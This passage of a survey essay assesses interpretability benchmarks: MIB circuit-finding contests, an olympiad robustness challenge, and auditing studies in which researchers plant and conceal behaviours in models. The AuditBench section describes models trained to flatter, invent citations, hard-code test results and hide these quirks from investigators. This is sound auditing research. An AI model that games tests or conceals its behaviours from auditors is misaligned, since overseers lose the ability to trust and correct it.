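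Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compared neurons with trained tools, as AxBench had done for SAEs. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Failure or correction?

Critics could reasonably count this as a failure to accumulate. Researchers spent years on a tool whose main motive may have been a mistake, and have now returned to the neurons they started with. No one published a second example like the car circuit for six years, although anyone could have looked for one. SAE scores did not reveal the possible mistake, because a longer list of features can reduce the reconstruction error, and so would probably have improved the scores, whether or not the network was in superposition.

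But explanations can accumulate even when later work corrects earlier work, provided that the later work also predicts more. Cammarata's account corrects the old explanation and gives reasons why the same car circuit and cat neuron looked as they did. This was possible because the original claim was specific enough to be wrong. It is less certain that the newer work predicts more. Tigges and colleagues made predictions that the older descriptions of neurons could not match, but they tested only one model, and their company has an interest in the result. Outside groups took up the claims within weeks and have so far confirmed some and qualified others.

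Superposition may still hold in a narrower form. Evidence that most neurons have one main job doesn't show that a network never uses overlapping patterns, and a concept can have its own neuron and still be spread over many others. For now the episode looks more like a slow correction than a wasted decade. That could change if independent raters in the labelling study find that far fewer than 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, because the field will then have replaced one under-tested idea with another.

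The saliency results are harder to count as accumulated explanation. ROAR and the sanity checks showed convincingly that several popular maps did not do what people thought. They did not explain why those maps failed or why squaring the noisy ones helped so much. Later researchers therefore learned which methods to distrust but little about how networks classify images.

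## Public contests for locating mechanisms in language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether researchers are getting better at the central task of mechanistic interpretability, finding the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. SAEBench, which covers only sparse autoencoders, and AxBench, which covers detecting and steering concepts, don't test this. The benchmark is the closest interpretability has come to an ImageNet, because everyone works on the same tasks and models, entrants can't see the data that decides their scores, and two public leaderboards list the results. It appeared in April 2025 and had its first contest the same year.

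The contest has two tracks. In the circuit track, entrants identify which of a model's connections matter for a task, either by scoring every connection or by submitting circuits of several sizes. In the causal variable track, they identify where in a model's activations a particular piece of information is stored, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

Both tracks use four tasks:

- completing a sentence with the right name
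- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?")
- answering school science questions

Interpretability researchers had already studied the tasks about names and arithmetic heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the other two tasks because hardly anyone had studied them. The causal variable track also includes a task about cities from an earlier benchmark, RAVEL.

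The four main models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 got 92 percent of the name sentences right but none of the additions, so it has no addition mechanism to look for.

Entrants can try their methods on a public test set, but the official scores come from a private one. For the name task, the private set uses names and objects that don't occur in the training data, so a method that relied on particular names would score lower.

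### Testing a circuit by patching

A model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If Mary gives the apple instead, the right completion is "John". In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on both sentences and record what each component does. They then run the first sentence again, but give some components the activity they had on the second. If patching one component makes the model switch from "Mary" to "John", that component helps determine the answer.

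Researchers test a whole circuit by patching everything outside it. If the circuit contains all the components that matter, the model should still answer "Mary".

The second sentence partly determines what the test measures. If it contained a random new name, for example, the model would have to choose between Mary and that name, which is a different problem. Mueller and colleagues therefore fixed the second sentence for each example, so that all entrants look for the same mechanism.

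The result of the test is the circuit's *faithfulness*,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's raw score for "Mary", the right answer, minus its raw score for "John". $N$ is the full network, with nothing patched. $C$ is the circuit, with everything outside it patched. $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component patched, so the model behaves as if it had read the second sentence.

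Suppose the full network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the fully patched one scores "John" 4 points above "Mary", so $m(N) = 4$ and $m(\varnothing) = -4$. A circuit that scores "Mary" 3.2 points above "John" has a faithfulness of $(3.2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.9$, which means it recovers 90 percent of the difference between the two networks.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some components push a model towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full network does. If it prefers "Mary" by 6.4 points, $f$ is $(6.4 + 4)/8 = 1.3$. Someone looking for the components that help with the task will prefer this circuit to one that scores 0.9, but someone who wants to know how the model behaves should prefer the 0.9 circuit, because its score is closer to 1.

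Earlier papers often mixed up these two aims, so Mueller and colleagues gave each its own score. Both scores cover circuits $C_k$ of every size, where $k$ is the share of the network's connections that the circuit may include:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be as high as possible, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) should be as close to 0 as possible. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and another's had 1.3, the second method would have the better CPR (1.3 against 0.9) but the worse CMD (0.3 against 0.1).

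The organisers measure $f$ at about ten circuit sizes, starting at 0.1 percent of the connections, and estimate the areas from those measurements. Each range of sizes counts in proportion to its width, so circuits with less than 1 percent of the connections, which a person could most easily study, get only a hundredth of the weight.

### Which circuit methods won

The most direct method is exact patching, which patches one connection at a time and measures the effect. It needs a separate run for every connection, which makes it too slow for larger models. Attribution patching, from 2023, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A 2024 refinement uses *integrated gradients*, a technique from saliency maps, to average the gradients at several points between the two sentences' inputs or, in another version, between their internal activations. Mask learning leaves the network unchanged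 and trains a mask to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the network's behaviour. Information flow routes keep a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, and need no patching.

The table gives some of the CMD scores. The last column is for a fifth model, which the researchers trained to do the name task with a circuit they had chosen. The idea came from InterpBench, an earlier collection of small networks with known circuits. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

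| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
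| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across CMD and CPR, though several other methods came close. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow. It also measures each connection separately, but removing several together can have a different effect from removing them one by one.

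The known circuit is the closest thing here to an external criterion, and its scores only partly match the other columns. Information flow routes and the overall winner both scored 0.71 on it, although information flow routes had far worse CMD scores. Exact patching did worse than random. This column covers one artificial network doing one task, so it can't overturn the main ranking, but it is the only one that shows whether a method found the right connections rather than a set that reproduces the right output.

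### Where a model keeps the carried one

In the causal variable track, researchers start from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. For example, the model might compute 17 + 25 by adding the units and carrying a one to the tens. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If an entrant has correctly located the carried digit, copying that part of the model's activity from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

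An entrant can look for the information in single neurons, SAE features or some other division of the model's activity. A "neuron" here is any one number in the list representing that activity at some point in the model. *Distributed alignment search* is the only baseline that learns its features for the particular variable. For neurons, SAE features and principal components (the directions in which the activity varies most), the researchers kept the existing features and trained a filter to choose among them. The percentages are averages over layers.

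| Features | Position of the answer, Gemma | Continent of a city, Gemma | Carried one, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
| SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| All the activity at once | 44 | 48 | 35 |

The supervised method won almost everywhere, as expected, since it was trained on the correct answers. SAE features generally did no better than neurons and often did worse, even though both used the same kind of filter. This result came out well over a year before Cammarata's essay about clean neurons, and it fits his view that neurons are a reasonable unit of analysis. It doesn't show that SAEs are useless for discovering variables nobody has thought of, because researchers specified every variable in this track in advance.

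The addition scores are hard to interpret because a low score can mean either that the method is bad or that the hypothesis is false. On Gemma, every method was at chance. The methods may have failed to find the carried digit, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have one, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect. ImageNet scores don't have this ambiguity, since a low score there means that the classifier is bad at the task.

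### The 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing language models, used the benchmark for its 2025 contest. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods and one team entered the causal variable track with two. The ImageNet contest drew far more entries. Some of the four teams also had ties to each other or to the organisers. One included several of the benchmark's makers, and two came largely from the same group in Munich.

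That group's circuit entry averaged the scores of four existing methods, in the hope that their errors would partly cancel. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compare their best ensemble with integrated gradients over inputs on the private test set:

| Score | Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD (0 is best) | Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
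| CMD | Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CPR (higher is better) | Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| CPR | Ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The ensemble clearly raised CPR, but its average CMD was the same as the baseline's. CMD has little room to improve on the easier tasks. Existing methods already scored 0.01 on names and 0.00 on arithmetic with Llama, so further gains would be smaller than the tables' rounding. The science questions leave more room. The best baseline for Llama scored 0.18 on the harder set, but none of the contest entries in the results table covered it.

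The ensemble's CMD on multiple choice looks better in the official results than in Mondorf and colleagues' comparison because the two use different baseline scores. Arad and colleagues give the baseline as 0.08, the number Mueller and colleagues had published. Mondorf and colleagues treat 0.08 as a public test score and give 0.05 for the private set. The ensemble's score of 0.04 is half the first baseline but only 0.01 below the second. The group's two simpler ensembles, at 0.07, are slightly better than the first baseline and slightly worse than the second. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they could not exactly reproduce the baselines on the public set. These differences are small, but they appeared in the benchmark's first contest and are the same kind of problem with baselines that the audits found in translation and metric learning.

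Yaniv Nikankin's team worked on how to choose connections once they have scores. The estimated effect of a connection can be positive on one sample of sentences and negative on another, so the team resampled the training data many times and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This gave CMD scores of 0.01 to 0.04 on names for all four models. On multiple choice with Llama, however, the method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A third team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. Its method matched the best score on names with GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 on the same task with Qwen, not far from random.

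Gains in the causal variable track were larger. The second Munich team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. On Llama, its two methods raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 percent and for its language from 63 to 72 percent. The simpler method did not improve the score for the carried 1 in addition problems, with 53 percent against 54.

Arad and colleagues want more controls before anyone takes these higher scores at face value, because a sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute a variable itself and then "find" it in a model that doesn't use it. One possible control is to run the method on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. If the method could still find which country a city is in, that knowledge would have come from the method itself.

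### Is this real progress?

Mueller and colleagues write that their results increase their confidence in "real progress in the field". In a footnote, they warn that studying the same tasks "can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions", and suggest that testing on new models and tasks could show whether earlier advances were real. Their own results allow a rough check, because two of the tasks were old and two were new.

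The step from attribution patching to integrated gradients over inputs is the clearest candidate for an advance. On the five combinations of an old task and a model, the newer method's CMD was at least as good on all five, averaging 0.02 against 0.05. On the six combinations with new tasks, it was better on one, tied on two and worse on three, averaging 0.11 against 0.10. The improvement in CMD therefore did not carry over to tasks that researchers had not already worked on. The improvement in CPR did carry over, since the newer method scored higher on all eleven combinations.

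How much this supports the claim depends on which score matters. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, and a circuit with a high CPR can be far from explaining it. On the names task with Gemma, integrated gradients over inputs reached a CPR, or average faithfulness, of 3.20. The full network has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so these circuits greatly exaggerate what the model does. The same method's CMD of 0.04 must come from different circuits, since an average faithfulness of 3.2 implies a CMD of at least 2.2. Presumably the organisers picked the connections with the largest helpful effects for CPR and those with the largest effects, helpful or harmful, for CMD.

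Even a perfect CMD would not show that a method had found the only circuit for a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change when the researcher's choices change. They drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from a task's examples and repeated the full circuit search on each sample. They used three models, three simple language tasks and methods from the attribution patching family. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 would score 14/26, or 0.54.

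The average was 0.561, but it rose to about 0.8 when the researchers generated new examples or paraphrased the prompts instead. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. On a task in which Llama has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one version of integrated gradients found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. They shared only three connections, which gives an overlap score of 0.086. Yet the two circuits were about equally accurate, giving a different output from the full model on 19 and 20 percent of the examples, so a score based on outputs would barely distinguish these very different explanations.

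Some of this instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for GPT-2 and found that a connection's effect typically varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching instead, the variation was often larger than the average.

The study has limits that matter for the comparison with MIB. Many of its circuits were tiny, with between 3 and 33 connections in the Llama experiments, and some were poor. On the name task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70 percent or more of examples, so their disagreement with one another is unsurprising. The overlap score counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues say that a stable core might remain even when minor connections change. They also note that newer methods, such as GIM, may behave differently.

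The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Mueller and colleagues make. Researchers have become better at quickly finding connections that are sufficient to reproduce a simple behaviour, and integrated gradients beat random guessing by a wide margin on a shared public test. Combining methods also raised one of the scores, a modest example of additive gains. None of this yet shows that later circuits explain more than earlier ones. ImageNet had a similar gap between scores and explanations, but nobody there claimed that a higher score meant a better explanation.

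### Predicting which answers will survive

A newer contest scores predictions about behaviour, so it does not require a known circuit. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, argue that MIB and InterpBench use settings too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. Their challenge is an offshoot of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition in which AI systems solve new olympiad-level problems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed.

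The organisers can find the correct prediction by running the model. They turn a problem into a template, such as a geometry problem in which a triangle's side lengths can vary, and generate new versions with known answers. They also reword problems, add distracting details and introduce typing errors. In the released data, a model's answer counts as robust if no kind of change lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as spurious if at least one kind lowers it by 25 or more. The organisers leave out the cases in between.

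Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on a single model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the model's internal activity was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 percentage points. The contest's rules allow purely statistical signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its words, so an entry could win without explaining any mechanism.

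According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, submissions were due by 25 October 2026 and the closing workshop is on 11 December. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December.

In November, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) described their entry in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*. They noticed that whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so robustness in this data seemed to depend much more on the problem than on the model. They trained probes to estimate, from a model's activity as it reads a problem, how long a reference model would reason about it, and then predicted "robust" for the easier problems.

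On the hidden validation cases, this method was right on 10 of 14 in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same answer for a given model was right on 9 and 12. With 14 cases, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so one extra correct answer is almost no evidence that the method is better. The probe did better on 34 labelled examples, getting 28 right, but a rule based only on the length of the problem's text got 24. The team had also used those examples to decide that easy problems should count as robust. On a different collection of mathematics problems, the harder problems were more robust.

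Ishraq and colleagues also re-examined the organisers' baseline, a probe whose 58 percent accuracy came from whichever layer of the model gave the best result. Its accuracy was 55.2 percent when they chose the layer on separate data and 50.1 percent when averaged over all layers, so much of the apparent signal came from picking a layer that happened to score well.

The scores also leaked information about the small hidden set. By submitting the same answer for all of one model's cases, the team could work out what share of them were robust, and it used those shares to set its thresholds. Combining 17 scores from an early phase of the contest left only two possible sets of labels for the 14 cases. The Ladder rule was designed to prevent this kind of leak on ordinary leaderboards. The final test uses new problems, so knowing the validation labels would not directly help there.

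Researchers also learn little from the probe about why answers fail. When the team pushed one model's activity in the direction the probe reads as "difficult", the probe's later readings changed but the model did not reason longer, at least at the one layer and strength they tried. The labels seem to depend heavily on one kind of change, an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem. The correct response is then to report that there is no solution. In a separate test on 164 contradictory problems, one of the contest's models never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts. In 44 percent of those attempts, it gave the answer to the original problem.

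## Finding behaviours planted in models

An auditor usually wants to know what a language model might do, such as flatter its users or favour one country's interests, before asking which connections are responsible. To test whether interpretability methods help find such behaviours, researchers plant one in a model and give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what it is. They score each method by how often the investigator finds the behaviour. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

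### The microprocessor precedent

The neuroscientists Jonas and Kording had already tried their field's methods on a system with known workings, the MOS 6502 chip from early Apple and Atari machines (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up three video games, which stood in for an animal's behaviours.

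They broke the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might damage small areas of a brain. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, but another 186 were each needed by only one game. Each transistor helps with a simple step such as addition, and a game needs whichever steps its code uses. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Some transistors also switched on at rates that followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

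Other methods partly succeeded. Jonas and Kording tested which regions' activity helped predict activity elsewhere, and correctly found that the instruction decoder influences the chip's status bits. In one game, though, the test failed to show that the accumulator, which holds results, influences the other registers. A technique that reduced all the activity to six patterns recovered the chip's clock signal. None of these results revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

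Jonas and Kording's study is a stronger warning about open-ended exploration than about controlled experiments. They think that breaking transistors would have been more informative if they had been able to isolate a single computation, and that someone who knew about adders could have looked for them. Circuit researchers do something similar when they compare two sentences that differ only in who gives the apple.

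### AuditBench

Jonas and Kording judged their results against what an engineering student would know. Model organisms let researchers replace that judgement with a score. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in February, all based on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They planted 14 behaviours in four ways each. The behaviours include giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained the models to conceal it, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

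The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged any of them right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

| Extra tool | What it adds | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
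| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Assisted prefilling | The model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6 |
| Petri | Records of automated conversations that probe for bad behaviour | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | The investigator also sees answers from a model pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |

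The three best tools are *black-box* tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, the same three techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0 percent, no better than chat.

*White-box* tools read or change a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity). On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four points.

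Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, a problem they call the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest three reasons for. The investigator often neglected useful tools, and never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools produced misleading evidence, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator also struggled to get from evidence to the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

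Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. For one group of models, they raised the number of runs that found hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the assisted black-box tools each raised it to 15.

AuditBench therefore measures a tool and an investigator together. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as investigators improve, and a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same evidence. But an auditor choosing a tool today has to treat difficulty of use as a drawback.

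### Pando

A white-box tool can also get undeserved credit for surfacing a hidden rule that the model would have described if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the "elicitation confounder". They designed their April benchmark to control for it.

Researchers planted decision rules in 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one scenario, each model reads ten facts about a car and answers yes or no to buying it, following a rule that depends on one to four of those facts. A two-fact rule might be to buy red cars with more than 200 horsepower and blue cars with less. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their answers, a third to give false reasons, and a third to give none.

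The investigator saw a model's answers to ten random cases and, in most set-ups, one tool's output for those cases. One language model wrote down the likely rule behind the answers, and another used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 more cases.

Let $D$ be the ten answered cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new case, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues proved that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

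$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ to someone who already knows the rest. If the explanation already settles the answer, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Each figure is uncertain by about two points.

| What the investigator had besides ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
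|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: vote among possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only the gradient methods reliably helped, by about three to five points. Relevance patching is a more elaborate way to trace how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the most likely words at that point, did no better than the ten answers alone.

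The last row makes the gains from looking inside the model less impressive. A simple program found the decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes on each new case. It was built on the assumption that the rule was a tree but had no access to the model's internals, and on models that gave false reasons it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. At least some of the improvement could therefore have come from better reasoning about the same ten answers.

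Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in identifying which facts a rule used. With no explanation, it scored 78.4 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named facts, compared with 61.6 for the ten answers alone. Much of this advantage disappeared in the predictions because the investigator also needed to know the cut-off points, such as the exact horsepower.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. They used each tool's output to score the importance of each fact, then measured what explained the variation in scores. For relevance patching, whether the fact belonged to the rule explained 56 percent of the variation. For the logit lens, it explained only 2 percent, while the type of fact (colour or horsepower, say) explained 47 percent. The logit lens mostly reflected the content of the model's input and revealed little about how the model reached its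 decision.

Finally, they let an AI coding agent try to raise the score. In about 25 hours it tested 78 variants and improved on relevance patching by one or two points, most of which was within the margin of error. It found no new source of information inside the model.

### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

A behaviour planted for a benchmark may be easier to find than one that a model picked up by itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that training a model on little besides the planted behaviour changes its activity in a recognisable way within the first few words of a text, even an unrelated one. An automated investigator that could see these changes did far better than investigators that could only chat with the model.

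In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They built 61 models, each with about a billion weights and one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods and two base models, and adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model's rate.

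Tools could still expose the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. In one test, Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between a trained model's activity and the original model's, then measured how much of the resulting probability went to words related to the quirk. One model brought up submarines in 80.5 percent of its answers on military topics and scored 0.03 on this test. Another did so in 75.2 percent and scored 0.69.

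No simple rule predicted which models' planted behaviours would be easy to find. The ranking of training methods by difficulty changed from quirk to quirk and often between the two base models. Earlier work had found that diluting the training data with unrelated material hid a behaviour, but here dilution made the behaviour harder for activation oracles to find in only two of eight comparisons. It made the behaviour easier to find in two and made little difference in the other four. Chance variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences, because shuffling the order of the data barely changed the results for the cake models, the only ones on which the researchers tried it.

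More realistic training tended to hide the quirks. When Szablewski and colleagues worked a quirk into one stage of a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, activation oracles and steering usually did worst or second worst. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the original models. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but activation oracles revealed them only 16.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.1 percent for the original models. The researchers suggest that the new models learned the quirks without the unnatural style of the original training data.

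These results make claims of progress on such benchmarks hard to interpret. If a new tool exposes 60 percent of the planted behaviours in a set of models and an older tool exposes 40 percent, the lead might depend on how the models were trained, whereas a lead that large on ImageNet would almost certainly survive new test images. In AuditBench, white-box tools beat ordinary chat on one group of models but did worse than chat on others. Researchers can't use a benchmark to decide which methods to drop if it ranks them inconsistently.

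Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many different ways and matched for how strongly they show the behaviour, and drawing no conclusion from any single model. The models they tested were small and the quirks trivial, so the variation may be different in larger models with dangerous behaviours. Most of their strongest results came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, and auditors of a new frontier model often have no such version.

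### Realism or a known mechanism

People who build these benchmarks face the dilemma from the debate about the missing filter. The mechanism of a realistically trained model is unknown, but forcing a model to use a known mechanism, as in InterpBench, may make it unrealistic. ImageNet's makers avoided this problem because they could label a photograph without changing it.

AuditBench and Pando avoid part of the dilemma by setting an easier task. Their makers know what each model does but not how, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store the rules as decision trees. An investigator could therefore get a perfect score on either benchmark without explaining any of the computation. Such a score may be enough for an auditor, but it is weaker evidence of accumulated explanation than the name of either field suggests, because research on mechanisms only starts from a correct description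 of behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues accept the loss of realism and argue that failures are still informative, since tools that struggle in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to cope with real audits. This assumes that artificial models are easier to read than real ones, which may not be true. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had kept only 86 percent of the original model's score for chat quality and 47 percent of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the models with less damage, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that had regained the most general knowledge and chat ability. Among 19 models from the Lottery collection, it also did better on those that had kept more general knowledge. Some of the tools' failures on Pando may therefore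 come from damage to the models.

Checks on the models can ease this part of the dilemma. Wang and colleagues propose that builders report whether a model shows the planted behaviour, whether it keeps its general abilities, and whether its answers and internal activity still look natural. None of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed had fully measured chat quality. Such checks can exclude badly damaged models, but a model could pass them all and still store a planted behaviour differently from a behaviour learned in ordinary training.

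Another approach is to study behaviours that models already have instead of planting them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

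Measured results like these are the known answers. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor three white-box tools that had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a network that describes activity in plain language. None improved its predictions. The same was true with predictors from OpenAI and Google, so a weak investigator is a less likely explanation here than in AuditBench. Karvonen had also led the work on activation oracles, so the researchers are unlikely to have neglected that tool. The tools' output usually mentioned both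 the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6 percent of cases had a plain-language description in which one caused the other.

This test excludes steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment. The test also removes the realism problem, but it doesn't provide a known mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues can show that the names "max" and "min" lead Gemma to the wrong range, but their experiments don't identify the computation by which those names cause the error.

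## How networks learn modular addition

Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups studied how small neural networks learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face, for example, 8 + 7 is 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. The groups had no leaderboard, and nobody had planted a mechanism in the networks for them to find, so their work is a good test of whether explanations can build on one another without a benchmark score.

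Researchers took up modular addition to explain *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network that groks memorises its training examples and fails on all others for a long time, then abruptly learns to answer those too. Small networks trained on modular addition do this reliably. With a modulus of 113, the task also has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can run a network on every one of them.

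### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of these questions and examined its weights. They concluded that the network places numbers on circles and adds them by adding their angles.

On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and can get those of the sum from two identities:

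$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 240 and 210 degrees, the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

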